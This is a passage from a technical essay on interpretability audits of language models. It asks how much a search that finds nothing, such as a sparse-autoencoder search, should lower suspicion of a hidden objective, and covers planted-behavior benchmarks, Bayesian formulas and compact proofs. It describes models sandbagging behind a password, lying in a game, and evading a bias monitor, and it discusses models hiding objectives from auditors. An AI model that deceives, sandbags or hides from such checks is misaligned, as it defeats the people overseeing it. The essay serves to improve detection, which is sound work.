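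A more capable investigator could improve the last stage, so these hit rates are not a permanent limit on what SAEs can do. The company Goodfire had trained the dictionary on the original Llama, so it might have had no feature for a concept that a model acquired with its hidden behavior. The scoring was generous in one way, since the agent could make nine wrong guesses without a penalty. Every model had a planted behavior, so the test can't show how often the agent would report one in a model that had none.

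### When some of the models are innocent

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran an audit that did include benign models. The audit, reported in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), studied sandbagging, in which a model conceals its abilities during testing. One team prepared five models. Two scored below their ability on certain tests, which the team proved with a password that restored their full performance. The other three were benign, though some had odd behaviors that might look suspicious.

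A second team had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and training probes for deception. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly flagging all three benign models. In a second phase, with 80 more hours and permission to train the models, the team found the sandbagger it had missed but still classified only two of the five correctly. An earlier trial with simpler models had gone better, although one sandbagger went undetected there too.

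Nobody used SAEs until the game was over and the answers were known. The SAEs showed some promise then, but Taylor and colleagues say this is not strong evidence that SAEs would have won the game. They also decline to estimate detection rates from ten models and a single team of auditors. Still, the result is a reason for caution when an audit finds nothing wrong, because a team of specialists spent four working weeks on five models and cleared one that was deliberately underperforming.

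### Planted objectives in the part left out

In one test, Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, found planted objectives by searching the part of a model's activations that a feature model leaves out. They first trained a single dictionary on the activations of four models. They then used the shared features to rebuild, as well as they could, the activations of a fifth model in which they had planted an objective, such as promoting a fictional dessert brand. They subtracted the rebuilt activations from the originals and trained a new SAE on what was left.

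The experiments used versions of Mistral and Qwen, two open models with about 7 billion parameters each. In all six runs, the planted objective was the highest-ranked feature in the leftover part. The more usual approach, training an SAE on the model's whole activations, was also tried on Mistral and did not rank the objective first. A dictionary trained on Mistral and one other model together also failed to rank it first.

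Wu and Che's test shows that an auditor who reads only the listed features can miss an objective that she could find by examining what those features leave out. It doesn't show that hidden objectives usually end up in the part an ordinary SAE leaves unexplained, which is different. Wu and Che designed their shared dictionary to leave out whatever is peculiar to the audited model, and it left about 59% of the variation in Mistral's activations unexplained. The objectives were also narrow and somewhat odd, which probably made them stand out.

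### Features that stay inactive when they should be active

In the party game described earlier, DeLeeuw and colleagues could tell from the assigned roles when the models were lying, so they didn't need to plant anything. Gemma's features with deception labels mostly did not activate during the lies. The one that activated reliably was a secrecy feature, and it may have been responding to the game's secret roles, which an honest player would also have read about.

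In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested how often features are inactive on text that should activate them. For each feature, they collected 15 passages that activated it and asked a language model to write 10 new passages of the same kind. The feature's sensitivity is the share of new passages that activate it. If a watermelon feature is active on 7 of 10 new passages about watermelons, its sensitivity is 0.7.

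They applied this to a dictionary of about a million features for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Most of the features they tested did well. But of 1,347 that an automated test had rated as highly interpretable, 82 were active on half of the new passages or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Poor passages don't explain these failures. When people compared 62 passages that had failed to activate a feature with ones that had succeeded, they rated 79% of the failures as indistinguishable from the feature's usual examples, and gave 83% of genuine examples the same rating.

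Only about 6% of the interpretable features therefore missed half or more of their own kind of text, but an auditor should probably expect worse, for two reasons. First, Tian and colleagues could test only features that were active at least 15 times in 2 million tokens and still worked on shortened passages. This excluded 79% of the features they sampled, including the rare ones, and many of the concepts that matter in an audit are rare.

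The other reason is that Tian and colleagues compared each feature with its own examples, whereas an auditor searches by label. In a preliminary experiment, they added automatically written descriptions of the features to the instructions for generating new passages. Those passages were less likely to activate the features, apparently because some descriptions were too general. A feature labeled "deception" that responds only to betrayal in novels could have perfect sensitivity by their measure and still miss nearly everything the auditor cares about.

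Larger dictionaries don't solve this problem. A larger dictionary is more likely to have a feature for a rare concept, but average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew for all seven kinds of SAE in the study.

### Labels that are wrong in both directions

A feature can also be active when the property in its label is absent. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, tested features that seem to represent reasoning. They found candidates in the usual way, by comparing feature activations on step-by-step solutions and ordinary web text and taking the 100 features that differed most. They repeated this for 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset.

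Researchers first inserted a few words typical of reasoning, such as "wait" or "let", into text that contained no reasoning. This noticeably activated between 45% and 90% of the candidate features, depending on the combination. They then had another language model look for counterexamples to 248 of the features that had passed this test. It wrote passages without reasoning that strongly activated a feature, such as a complaint about a noisy coffee machine in the style of someone thinking aloud. It also reworded real reasoning so that the feature barely responded. None of the 248 features passed this second test.

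This is a severe test, because the language model had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples. It shows that each feature can fail in both directions, but not how often it would fail on ordinary text. Ma and colleagues also say that reasoning could be spread over many features, which their method would not detect. The study later appeared at ICML, a major machine learning conference, as *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*

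Ma and colleagues also explain why an SAE might prefer superficial cues. Suppose the dictionary is ideal, with perpendicular directions of length 1. The strengths $z_j$ that minimize the squared error plus $\lambda \sum_j |z_j|$ are then

$$z_j = \text{sign}(h_j)\,\max\left(|h_j| - \tfrac{\lambda}{2},\ 0\right)$$

where $h_j$ is the activation's true value along direction $j$. The penalty shrinks every value by $\lambda/2$ and sets the smaller ones to zero. Let $\lambda$ be 0.4, so that each value shrinks by 0.2. A stock phrase that most reasoning texts share might have a value of 1 along one direction, which shrinks to 0.8. The rest of the reasoning varies from text to text, so suppose that it is spread over 100 directions with typical values of 0.1. Before the penalty, the two parts contribute equally to the squared length of the activation. Afterwards the phrase keeps 64% of its contribution,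 and the reasoning keeps only about 1%.

Real SAEs are messier than this, but the same could easily happen with deception, which can take many forms and often comes with familiar words. A feature labeled "deception" might then respond mainly to those words. If it stays inactive, the auditor learns that those words are absent, but not whether the model is being deceptive.

### Descriptions in words

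Some newer tools describe an activation in English instead of listing features. AuditBench tested one, an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. It was among the best of the tools that use the model's internals. It found the opposition to AI regulation in 14 of 16 runs, compared with 8 for the SAE. But on the easiest type of model, it beat chat alone on only 8 of the 14 behaviors, and it did not help reveal the special treatment of Anthropic researchers.

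In Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, one copy of the model turns an activation into a few short phrases, and another copy tries to rebuild the activation from those phrases. Training rewards the pair for rebuilding it accurately. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) reports that the rebuilt activations for three Claude models reproduced 60 to 80% of the variation, and that each autoencoder read only one layer, about two thirds of the way through the network. These descriptions therefore leave out about as much as the feature lists for Claude 3 Sonnet did. They probably also have a similar bias, since leaving out a property that barely changes the activation barely lowers the pair's reward.

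Šekrst and Geld mainly object that a phrase can help to rebuild an activation without correctly describing what the activation does. They also worry that a regulator will treat a missing explanation as exoneration, which seems justified. In the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, a verbalizer detected thoughts of grading that the feature list had missed. This is a good reason to use both kinds of tool, but the verbalizer could also have missed other things.

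| Test and target | Search | Hits | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues: hidden objective | Four human teams | 3 teams | 1 team | No innocent models |
| Anthropic: the same objective | One AI investigator | 13% of runs | 87% | Not reported |
| Anthropic: the same objective | Many investigators combined | 42% of runs | 58% | Not reported |
| Anthropic: 10 planted behaviors | Agent that only converses | 7 | 3 | Not counted |
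| Sheshadri and colleagues: 56 models | Chat alone | 35.5% of runs | 64.5% | No innocent models |
| Sheshadri and colleagues: 56 models | Chat and the best extra tool | 58.0% of runs | 42.0% | No innocent models |
| Sheshadri and colleagues: opposition to AI regulation, one model | Chat alone | 1 of 16 runs | 15 | No innocent models |
| Sheshadri and colleagues: the same model | Chat and SAE features | 8 of 16 runs | 8 | No innocent models |
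| Sheshadri and colleagues: the same model | Chat and activation oracle | 14 of 16 runs | 2 | No innocent models |
| Taylor and colleagues: two sandbaggers among five models | Transcripts, prompts and probes | 1 | 1 | 3 of 3 innocent models |
| DeLeeuw and colleagues: lies in a party game | Gemma features with related labels | 1 feature reliably active | At least 4 mostly inactive | Not reported |
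| Tian and colleagues: new text like a feature's own examples | 1,347 interpretable features | 1,265 active on more than half | 82 active on half or fewer | Not measured |
| Ma and colleagues: reasoning | 248 features that passed the word test | None reliable | All 248 missed some reasoning | All 248 active on some other text |

### Can anyone label an example of deception?

The main objection to using these numbers is specific to deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest to test a deception detector, and that they don't yet have suitable ones. They are concerned with strategic deception, in which a model tries to make someone believe something false to achieve some outcome. Whether a model is doing this depends on its beliefs and goals,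 and its answer alone may not be enough to determine either.

A bluffing poker player wants opponents to believe something false. A dog that whines at the door as though it needs the toilet, and then plays in the garden, may want the same of its owner, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. One test is whether it keeps whining when its owner is obviously skeptical. Many examples of deceptive models are ambiguous in the same way. In one study, a model learned to summarize loan applications from certain nationalities in more critical language, which got its bias past a monitor that looked for explicit mentions of nationality. The model could have been planning to fool the monitor or have acquired a habit of harsher wording.

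Role-play also makes it hard to tell whether a model is being deceptive. One common honesty test casts the model as a secret service agent guarding a hidden facility under the White House. If the model denies that the facility exists, it might be deceiving someone or just playing its part. Prompts can also change what a model seems to believe, so a statement that looks like a lie may be an honest mistake.

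Smith and colleagues conclude that training a behavior into a model is a promising method but doesn't avoid these problems, which may affect several of the results above. The sandbagging models had learned to do worse unless they saw a password, which need not involve any strategy. The party game gave each model a role and told it to play ruthlessly. If Gemma treated this as a game, the table may count correct negatives as misses where Gemma's features for betrayal and political falsehood stayed inactive.

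The hit rates may not carry over to naturally occurring goals either, and it's hard to say whether they are too high or too low. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training changes only a small and fairly readable part of a model, so a planted behavior could be easier to find than one that developed gradually. But Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to sandbag, and think this may have made them harder to detect than models that start sandbagging by accident.

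These are good reasons not to treat 35.5% or 58% as the sensitivity of a real audit. But a planted behavior can still show that a search fails. Sheshadri and colleagues had checked that the model argued against AI regulation more than the original Llama did, and the agent missed this. We can establish that without deciding what the model believed or intended, and it is enough to disprove the claim that this kind of search would notice any hidden behavior. A successful search shows much less, since the next behavior may be harder to find.

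Smith and colleagues acknowledge a limit to the reply. A detector could in principle recognize strategic deception perfectly and never respond to habits, so failing to detect planted habits wouldn't prove that it misses strategic deception. The searches tested so far seem unlikely to work this way, but none of the results rules it out.

If researchers can't label examples of strategic deception, they can't measure how often a search misses it. An auditor who wants to report that a model has none then has no evidence that her search would have found it. For behaviors that people can check from the outside, such as hiding failed tests, she can get that evidence by planting the behavior in a copy of the model and counting how often her search finds it.

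## How much should a search that finds nothing lower our confidence?

A search that finds nothing should lower an auditor's confidence that the target is there, and by how much depends mainly on the search's sensitivity. If she starts with a 10% suspicion, a search that finds three out of four targets would lower it to about 3%, while one that finds one in five would leave it near 9%. She can measure the sensitivity by planting behaviors in a copy of the model, but the measured figure can easily make a null result look more reassuring than it is.

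### The slogan about absence of evidence

Statisticians often say that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Taken literally, this is false. The philosopher Elliott Sober argued as much in a 2009 paper, and Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, a commentary on it, sets out the proof. Let $h$ be the hypothesis that the target is present and $e$ the event that the search finds it. Then

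$$P(e \mid h) > P(e \mid \neg h) \iff P(\neg e \mid h) < P(\neg e \mid \neg h)$$

because finding and not finding have probabilities that add up to 1 under either hypothesis. So if a hit would count in favor of the target's presence, a miss has to count at least a little against it. Sober concludes that the slogan must mean something weaker, namely that absence of evidence is usually not very much evidence of absence.

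The weaker version matches a concern raised by the medical statisticians Altman and Bland (1995) in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*. Doctors were calling a trial "negative" when it found no statistically significant difference between two treatments, even though most trials were too small to detect one. Of 71 such trials in a leading journal, only 30% were large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting even a 50% difference in effectiveness. One trial compared two treatments for internal bleeding in 100 patients, although a calculation had called for 1,800. It had a 5% chance of a significant result if there was a worthwhile difference, the same chance a trial has by convention if there is no difference at all. A non-significant result was therefore equally likely in both cases and gave no reason to favor either. The researchers nevertheless concluded that the treatments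 were equally effective, although their data were consistent with cure rates up to 20 percentage points apart.

### The formula

Let $p$ be the auditor's probability, before the search, that the model has the target. Let $s$ be the search's sensitivity and $f$ its false-alarm rate, the probability that it reports a target in a model that has none. By Bayes' rule, her probability after a null result should be

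$$P(\text{target} \mid \text{null result}) = \frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s) + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

Counting models makes the reason easier to see. The numbers in this example are illustrative, as are all the values of $p$, $s$ and $f$ below. In this example, 100 of 1,000 models have a hidden objective, and the search has a sensitivity of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The search finds 75 of the 100 and misses 25. It wrongly flags 45 of the other 900 and clears 855. Of the 880 null results, 25, or about 2.8%, come from models with a hidden objective. If the sensitivity is only 20%, the search misses 80, and the share rises to 80 out of 935, or about 8.6%.

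The answer also depends a lot on the starting probability. With the false-alarm rate still at 5%, the formula gives:

| Sensitivity | Starting at 1% | Starting at 10% | Starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8% | 8.6% | 46% |
| 75% | 0.3% | 2.8% | 21% |
| 95% | 0.05% | 0.6% | 5% |

A null result multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor, $(1-s)/(1-f)$, so people who start from different probabilities can agree on the effect of the search even though they end with different probabilities. The factor is about 0.26 for the 75% search and 0.84 for the 20% one. Readers can apply it to their own starting odds if the auditor reports $s$ and $f$, but not if she reports only that she found nothing.

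When $s$ equals $f$, the factor is 1, as in the trial with 100 patients, and a null result is not evidence either way. When $s$ is lower than $f$, a null result is evidence that the target is present. The first phase of the UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging audit fits this second case, since the only model the auditors cleared was a sandbagger, but five models are too few to estimate either rate.

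### What a perfect score on a few targets proves

Suppose the auditor plants three targets and finds all three. If she puts $s = 100\%$ into the formula, a null result on the real model reduces the probability of a hidden objective to zero, which three trials are too few to justify.

If the search's true miss rate is $m$, it catches $n$ independent targets in a row with probability $(1-m)^n$. The highest miss rate that is still compatible with a perfect score, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

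$$(1-m)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad m = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For three targets this gives $m \approx 63\%$, so a search that misses almost two thirds of its targets would still find all three one time in twenty. With a sensitivity of 37%, a null result lowers a suspicion from 10% to only 6.9%.

For larger numbers there is a simple approximation. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about $-3$, and $\log(1-m)$ is close to $-m$ when $m$ is small, so

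$$m \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A search that catches all 30 of 30 known cases could still have a miss rate of about 10%, the upper bound at 95% confidence. Getting that bound below 5% takes 59 catches without a miss, and getting it below 1% takes 299.

The tests have to be on different targets, not repeated attempts on the same one. AuditBench ran its investigator 896 times with each tool but planted only 14 kinds of behavior. If a tool had found all 14 every time, its miss rate on new kinds of behavior could still have been as high as 19%, even if those 14 were a random sample of the kinds that matter.

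*Confidence intervals illuminate absence of evidence* (Altman and Bland, 2004) similarly recommends that medical researchers report the effects a trial hasn't ruled out. One of its examples is a trial whose researchers concluded that removing children's adenoids does not prevent ear infections, although the 95% confidence interval included an 18-percentage-point reduction in the risk of further infections. The equivalent for an audit is to report both the observed sensitivity and the lowest sensitivity consistent with the results on planted targets.

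### Planted targets and natural ones

Even a test with 299 planted targets would measure the search's sensitivity only to targets like those. Strevens, in his reply to Sober, explains why this limit matters much more for null results than for discoveries.

Suppose an expedition digs for fossils of a form intermediate between two species. If it finds one, everyone will agree that the form existed, however likely they thought a find was, because only animals that lived can leave fossils. If it finds none, how much that counts against the form's existence depends on how likely a find would have been if the form had existed. That depends on where the animals lived, what preyed on them, how many turned into fossils, and whether any of those fossils ended up where the expedition dug. Scientists disagree about all of this, so they can agree that the failure is evidence against the form's existence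 but not on how strong that evidence is. They therefore can't settle whether the form never existed or they haven't looked hard enough.

Strevens therefore suggests reading the slogan as a claim about objective evidence, meaning evidence whose weight everyone can agree on. He is interpreting the slogan, not defending it. On this reading, no amount of fruitless searching would count as scientific evidence that something doesn't exist unless someone had searched everywhere, which he finds rather extreme.

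Auditors can do better than the expedition, because they can bury their own fossils. A planted behavior gives a sensitivity that anyone can check by repeating the experiment. The disagreement then moves to whether the real target resembles the planted ones. Philosophers call this a reference-class problem: the same case belongs to many classes, with a different success rate in each, and nothing in the data picks out the right class. Strevens writes the probability of a find as a weighted sum over background assumptions, and we can write the sensitivity in the same way:

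$$s = \sum_i w_i\, s_i$$

Here $s_i$ is the search's sensitivity to targets of kind $i$, and $w_i$ is the share of real cases of that kind. Researchers can measure $s_i$ by planting targets of kind $i$, if they know how to, but they can't measure the weights $w_i$ this way.

Suppose the search finds 75% of the kind of objective that researchers have planted, but half of the real cases are of an untested kind, which it finds only 10% of the time. Its overall sensitivity is then

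$$0.5 \times 0.75 + 0.5 \times 0.10 = 42.5\%$$

and a null result takes the auditor from 10% to about 6.3%, not 2.8%. The remaining suspicion also changes its composition. Before the search, the tested and untested kinds were equally likely. Afterwards the untested kind accounts for 78% of what remains, since the search has ruled out most of the other kind. Her next test should therefore look for something she hasn't yet tried to plant.

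Nobody knows the weights, or whether natural targets are easier or harder to find than planted ones. But an auditor can compute the result under several assumptions about both and report the range, to show how much the result depends on them.

In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer objects to judging missing evidence purely by how strongly researchers expected to find it. Geologists who study the distant past routinely use missing evidence, even though they usually don't expect to find much. Brewer thinks they are justified because it helps them investigate auxiliary hypotheses, the background assumptions that connect a theory to what someone should find. A null result from an audit with low sensitivity is likewise a reason to check, for example, whether the test prompts could have brought out the behavior at all. But using the result this way doesn't make it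 stronger evidence. It should lower the auditor's probability that the network has the capability or goal only a little, and lowering it much further takes a more sensitive search.

### Models that hide

A model with a hidden objective may have a reason to avoid detection that other models lack. This makes the reference-class problem more troubling, because the sensitivity measured on planted models would then be wrong for the models that matter most to detect.

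The formula can handle this if the auditor splits her hypothesis. Suppose she gives 8% to an objective that the model doesn't hide from her search, 2% to one that it hides perfectly, and 90% to no hidden objective. The search misses a quarter of the unhidden objectives and all of the hidden ones. After a null result, the probability of some hidden objective is

$$\frac{0.08 \times 0.25 + 0.02 \times 1}{0.08 \times 0.25 + 0.02 \times 1 + 0.90 \times 0.95} \approx 4.5\%$$

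The probability of a perfectly hidden objective has gone up slightly, from 2% to 2.2%, because the search was certain to find nothing if that hypothesis was true, but might have found something under the others. For the same reason, repeating the search would never lower that probability.

The total still fell by more than half, so some people go too far when they take this as proof that null results are worthless against a capable model. Perfect hiding is also a strong assumption when the search looks inside the network. A model's output can conceal a fact about the situation, but the model can't act on that fact without some trace of it in its activations. A feature list may still have no entry for that trace.

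Researchers can also train planted models to evade the search and measure how far its sensitivity falls. AuditBench did something similar by training its models not to confess. Such tests cover only the kinds of evasion that researchers can produce, and a more capable model might evade the search better. So the auditor still has to assign some probability to a kind of target that her search can't find, which limits how reassuring a null result can be.

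### When two searches miss the same things

A second search helps most when its misses have nothing to do with the first one's. Two independent searches with a sensitivity of 75% both miss a target with probability $0.25^2$, or 6.25%. If their false alarms are independent too, two null results take a 10% suspicion down to

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.25^2}{0.1 \times 0.25^2 + 0.9 \times 0.95^2} \approx 0.8\%$$

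If the searches instead make exactly the same mistakes, the second null result was certain after the first, and the suspicion stays at 2.8%. In general, when the correlation between their misses is $\rho$, both miss with probability

$$(1-s)^2 + \rho\, s(1-s)$$

With a correlation of 0.5 for both the misses and the false alarms, the result is about 1.8%.

Tools that read the same dictionary are likely to miss the same targets. An auditor might search the labels, train a classifier on the feature activity, and turn up suspicious features to see what happens. If the dictionary has no usable feature for the target, all three methods may fail. Suppose the dictionary has a usable feature in 80% of cases, and each tool finds the target in 15 out of 16 of those cases. Each tool then has a sensitivity of 75%. If two tools find nothing, the auditor's suspicion is still 2.4%, and adding more tools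 can't lower it below about 2.2%.

Searches' misses can also be correlated when their tools share no parts, because we don't know which kind of target is present. Suppose we add a second search with the same strengths as the one that finds 75% of the tested kind of objective and 10% of the untested kind. If the second search also finds nothing, and the two searches' misses are independent within each kind, the suspicion falls from 6.3% to 5.1%. Treating them as two independent searches, each with a sensitivity of 42.5%, would give 3.9%.

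She could train a new dictionary for each search. Paulo and Belrose (2025) found in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that dictionaries differ a lot even when only the random starting values (the seed) change. They paired the features of two SAEs to maximize similarity, and counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its partner's. Only 30% of the features were shared between two SAEs with about 131,000 features each, trained on Meta's Llama 3 8B. Many of the unshared features were interpretable. In a smaller model, one SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its closest partner in the other SAE responded to short strings of characters inside longer words.

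This suggests that a fresh dictionary would catch some of what the old one missed. But part of the difference may arise because the two dictionaries divide the same material differently. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and checked how often each feature reappeared. On average, a feature had a close match in about 75% of the other SAEs. Roughly half reappeared almost every time, and about a tenth almost never did. Yet together, the rare features covered much the same set of directions in every SAE. The researchers reproduced this with artificial data in which 20 of the true features lay in one plane. The SAEs reliably found the plane, but they found the individual features only about a quarter of the time.

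A concept stored in such a region could lack a clean feature in every dictionary. Using new seeds also doesn't help find concepts that barely appear in the shared training text. To make the misses closer to independent, the auditor would probably have to retrain on different text, use probes on the original activations, or test behavior.

### Estimating what nobody has found

Ecologists also estimate how much they have missed, using the species they have seen only once. Suppose an ecologist nets 1,000 butterflies, and 60 species turn up exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, puts the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species at $60/1{,}000$, or 6%.

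To see why this works, let $q_i$ be the share of all butterflies that belong to species $i$. The expected number of species seen exactly once in $n$ catches, divided by $n$, is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i n\,q_i(1-q_i)^{n-1} = \sum_i q_i(1-q_i)^{n-1}$$

The right-hand side is the chance that a butterfly belongs to a species not found among $n-1$ other catches. We can compute the estimate without knowing how many species exist or how common they are. *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator* (2021) works out the largest mean squared error the estimate can have for a given sample size and number of species.

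An activation has many features at once, unlike a butterfly, which belongs to one species. Ayed, Battiston and colleagues (2019) study this kind of data, which also arises in genetics, in *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models*. They estimate how many new features the next observation will show with a formula of the same form, the number of features seen once divided by the number of observations.

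No published study appears to have used SAEs to estimate the number of undiscovered features in a network this way. Using tokens as the observations wouldn't work, because running more tokens through a fixed dictionary can't reveal features it lacks. Treating whole dictionaries as the observations is more promising. Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs with 32,768 features each on a small model, and about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the others. By the Good-Turing formula, a tenth SAE would add about 11,500 features that the first nine lacked.

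That number would be hard to interpret, because it isn't clear what counts as a species. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that two features can have identical directions and never be active together, or have perpendicular directions and always be active together, so whether they count as one feature or two depends on the measure of similarity we choose. And if Gerasimov and colleagues are right, many of the 11,500 would be new ways of dividing up material already found. Their method also found mostly unstable features in a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing, so a large estimate need not mean there is anything to discover.

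The estimate would also depend on the SAEs' sparsity setting and amount of training data. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64% of features were stable across seeds when the sparsity setting was 64, about 56% at 128, and almost none at 256. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs trained on 5 million tokens recovered much of the reconstruction quality of one trained on 500 million, but reproducible features required more data. An SAE trained on little data could therefore score well on reconstruction and still add many features to the count that other training runs wouldn't reproduce.

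The dictionaries also aren't independent samples, because they share a training text and a loss. A feature that all of them are bound to miss does not affect the count. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, show how this could happen on a large scale. If one common property is curved, an SAE may keep lowering its loss by covering the curve with more features instead of learning rarer properties. In their simulation, an SAE with 100 million features discovered only 3 million properties. They leave open whether real SAEs behave this way, and some of the curved shapes they tried did not cause the problem.

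Extrapolating from common features to rare ones is also risky. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that the least-used features in three SAEs were active even less often than the trend among the other features predicts.

Researchers could use artificial data to test estimates of how many features remain undiscovered. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) provides activations built from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. Researchers could train several SAEs on these activations, estimate the number of undiscovered features, and compare the estimate with the true number.

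Even an accurate estimate wouldn't answer the auditor's question, which is about a single feature that may be very rare. Good-Turing measures how often new species turn up, not how many there are. The ecologist's 6% could be 60 species that each make up 0.1% of the butterflies, or 6,000 that each make up 0.001%. Learning that 11,500 features are missing would give the auditor good reason not to treat her list as complete, but it wouldn't show whether deception is one of them. Planting the target and searching for it is still a more direct test of that.

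## Can the effect of the omitted part be bounded?

Researchers can bound the effect of the omitted part, but so far they have done so mostly in very small networks or one layer at a time, and many of the bounds are too loose to be conclusive. With a bound, an auditor doesn't need to know what the reconstruction error contains if she can show that no error of that size could change the model's decision. If she can't show this, she can still try to erase the property from the activations, run the model on its features alone, or train the model to do what it supposedly can't do.

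### Worst case and typical case

Suppose a later layer makes a decision with a linear readout, which multiplies the activation by a vector $w$ and checks whether the result is above a threshold. Since $x = \text{SAE}(x) + e$, the error contributes $w \cdot e$ to the result. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

$$|w \cdot e| \le \lVert w \rVert\, \lVert e \rVert$$

If the error has a norm (length) of 5 and the readout has a norm of 2, the error can move the result by at most 10. It moves it that far only if the two vectors are parallel. If the error points in a random direction in 4,096 dimensions, its typical effect is much smaller:

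$$\frac{\lVert w \rVert\, \lVert e \rVert}{\sqrt{4096}} = \frac{10}{64} \approx 0.16$$

This is because a random error spreads its squared length evenly over all the dimensions, and the readout responds to only one direction.

Suppose a change of 3 would flip the decision. The typical effect is about 19 times too small, but the worst case is more than large enough, so the guarantee fails. To move the result by 3, the error needs a cosine similarity of only 0.3 with the readout, which means 9% of its squared length lies along that direction. For a random error, that share is about 0.02%. But the auditor can't assume the error is random, since Engels and colleagues could predict about half of it with a fixed matrix. And if the error contains a variable that the network uses, training will have aligned that variable with whatever reads it.

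The auditor needs neither number for an activation she already has, because she can compute $w \cdot e$ exactly. She needs a bound for the inputs she hasn't tried, which requires knowing how large $e$ could get on any of them. She can't learn this from her test prompts. In the toy coding assistant, $e$ was small and harmless on every ordinary prompt, but not when the user promised to ship the code unread.

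Worst-case bounds also grow from layer to layer. Let $\varepsilon_l$ be the largest possible gap between the real and the rebuilt activation at layer $l$. If a layer can stretch a gap by a factor of at most $K$, and rebuilding adds a new error of at most $\eta$, then

$$\varepsilon_l \le K\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \eta$$

With $K = 2$ and $\eta = 1$, the bound is 1 after one layer, 3 after two, 7 after three, and 1,023 after ten. The real gap may stay small because errors from different layers partly cancel, but a worst-case bound must hold even when they don't. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) uses a recursion of this form, and its bounds for a whole model are too large to guarantee anything.

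### Compact proofs

The bounds are tighter when researchers understand most of the network. A compact proof uses an explanation of a network to guarantee something about its accuracy, with much less computation than checking every input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* on 151 small transformers that read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. They trained each transformer from different random starting values, with one layer and one attention head, the component that moves information between tokens. A computer can check all $64^4$ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, and the transformers' average accuracy on them was 99.92%.

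In these transformers, the head pays about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the next smaller one, then copies what it attends to. Attention also depends slightly on each number's position in the list. Removing this dependence left the accuracy essentially unchanged, at 99.93%, and most researchers would take this as good evidence that position doesn't matter.

Gross and colleagues went further by setting the unexplained parts to whatever values would do the most damage. If the model still gets an input right, it will do so whatever those parts contain. One worst case can cover many inputs, so this takes much less computation than running every input. A proof that used only the coarse structure of the network guaranteed an average accuracy of 95.3%, using about four million times fewer operations than checking every input. Proofs that relied on more of the explanation needed even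 fewer operations, but the best of them guaranteed only 70%, others about 28%, and a few almost nothing.

The loss came largely from small errors adding up. The matrix that determines attention has one main pattern, about 620 times stronger than the next, so replacing the matrix with that pattern adds little error. But the matrix is a product of several others. When the researchers simplified each of those separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the guarantee became trivial. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in practice. If they are right, better feature models won't necessarily make the bounds much tighter.

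Even the 95.3% guarantee allows mistakes on about 790,000 inputs, so a network that failed on all 4,096 lists starting with 17 and 42 could still satisfy it. To exclude a behavior that occurs on one input in 100,000, a proof would have to guarantee an accuracy above 99.999%. It would also need an exact definition of a correct output, which exists for "the largest of four numbers" but not for "an answer that doesn't deceive the user".

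Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, applied the method to networks with one hidden layer that learn to combine two reorderings of five objects. They built an idealized network from their explanation and computed how far its score for the right answer exceeded its scores for the others. Then they bounded how much the real network's scores could differ from the idealized ones. Where the gap was too large for those differences to change which answer scored highest, the real network had to be right too. This guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained, and was three times faster than checking every input.

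Two earlier teams published different explanations of the same kind of network, but neither explanation was enough to give a useful guarantee about the network's accuracy. An explanation can therefore be convincing enough to publish and still leave out too much to support one.

Writing such proofs by hand isn't practical for language models. *Interactions between crosscoder features* describes how to construct one automatically from a crosscoder, which is like an SAE but rebuilds the activations of several layers from one shared list of active features. The study used a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories. It obtained no useful bound for the whole model, but its bounds within a single MLP layer (the part of a transformer block that processes each token separately) were non-trivial. Much of the difficulty is that several features feed the same neuron, whose output is not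 the sum of their separate effects. In a standard crosscoder, the strongest feature supplied about 30% of the total input to a neuron. Penalizing the other features during training raised this to 80% and increased the reconstruction loss by only 20%. This should make such proofs easier, at least for small models.

### How large can an SAE's error get?

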